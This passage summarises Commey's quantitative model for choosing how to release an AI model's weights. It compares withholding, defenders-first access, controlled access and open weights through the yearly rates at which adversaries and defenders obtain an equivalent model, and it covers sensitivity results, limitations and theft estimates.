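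If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders look for an equivalent elsewhere. Adversaries might steal the model, distill it, develop their own or use a foreign one. Commey assumes that each group succeeds at a constant yearly rate, as in the theft formula above, and calculates that rate by adding the rates for the group's different routes. In his illustrative baseline, the rate is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have an equivalent, so withholding would delay defenders more.

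This doesn't make publication the better choice. Open weights would give opportunistic attackers almost the full benefit of the model, since they have few other ways to get one. In the baseline, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later, though releasing open weights with default safeguards does almost as well. The baseline wait before publication is 1.72 years, but Commey doesn't recommend it because it is close to the two-year limit he imposed.

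Commey then varied 13 of the assumptions across 2,048 combinations. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, defenders first in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges he chose, and they are not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. It also came out best more often when opportunistic misuse was severe, in 38.2% of cases in the highest quarter of the severity range and 2.5% in the lowest.

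The model has several other limitations:

- Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data.
- Each group gets an equivalent independently of the others, which rules out a thief who posts the weights for everyone at once.
- A group either has an adequate equivalent or has nothing.
- The social cost of a catastrophe is an input, so the model cannot show how much weight it deserves.
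- The choice comes after training and concerns access, so the model does not compare different times for testing or security work.

One way to estimate how much harm theft adds is to count only the cases where theft is the first way an adversary gets the model. Suppose theft accounts for 0.05 of the adversaries' total rate of 0.95 per year. The chance of theft within nine months is 3.7%, but the chance that it happens before any other route succeeds is 2.7%. If the other routes had a combined rate of only 0.2, as they might for a model nobody outside the company can use, the second figure would be 3.4%. Anyone who uses these lower figures for P should not also reduce H to account for the other routes, because that would count them twice.

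Commey also considers a state that already has an equivalent model, through theft or otherwise. Withholding the developer's model then doesn't limit that state's abilities, but it may still leave defenders without a useful tool. Withholding it makes sense only if the misuse and lasting harm this prevents outweigh that loss. A developer may not know about a theft, so it could keep defenders waiting to protect an advantage that no longer exists.

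Securing the weights makes a head start for defenders more valuable. In one of Commey's examples, selected defenders deploy protections at a rate of 0.5 a year and adversaries get an equivalent model at a rate of 4 a year. Even with a year's head start, a given defender has only an 11% chance of being ready before the adversaries. If better security and obstacles to distillation cut the adversaries' rate to 1 a year, the chance rises to 26%. It would rise further if defenders could deploy faster, so a developer that holds a model back for their benefit should also help them use it.
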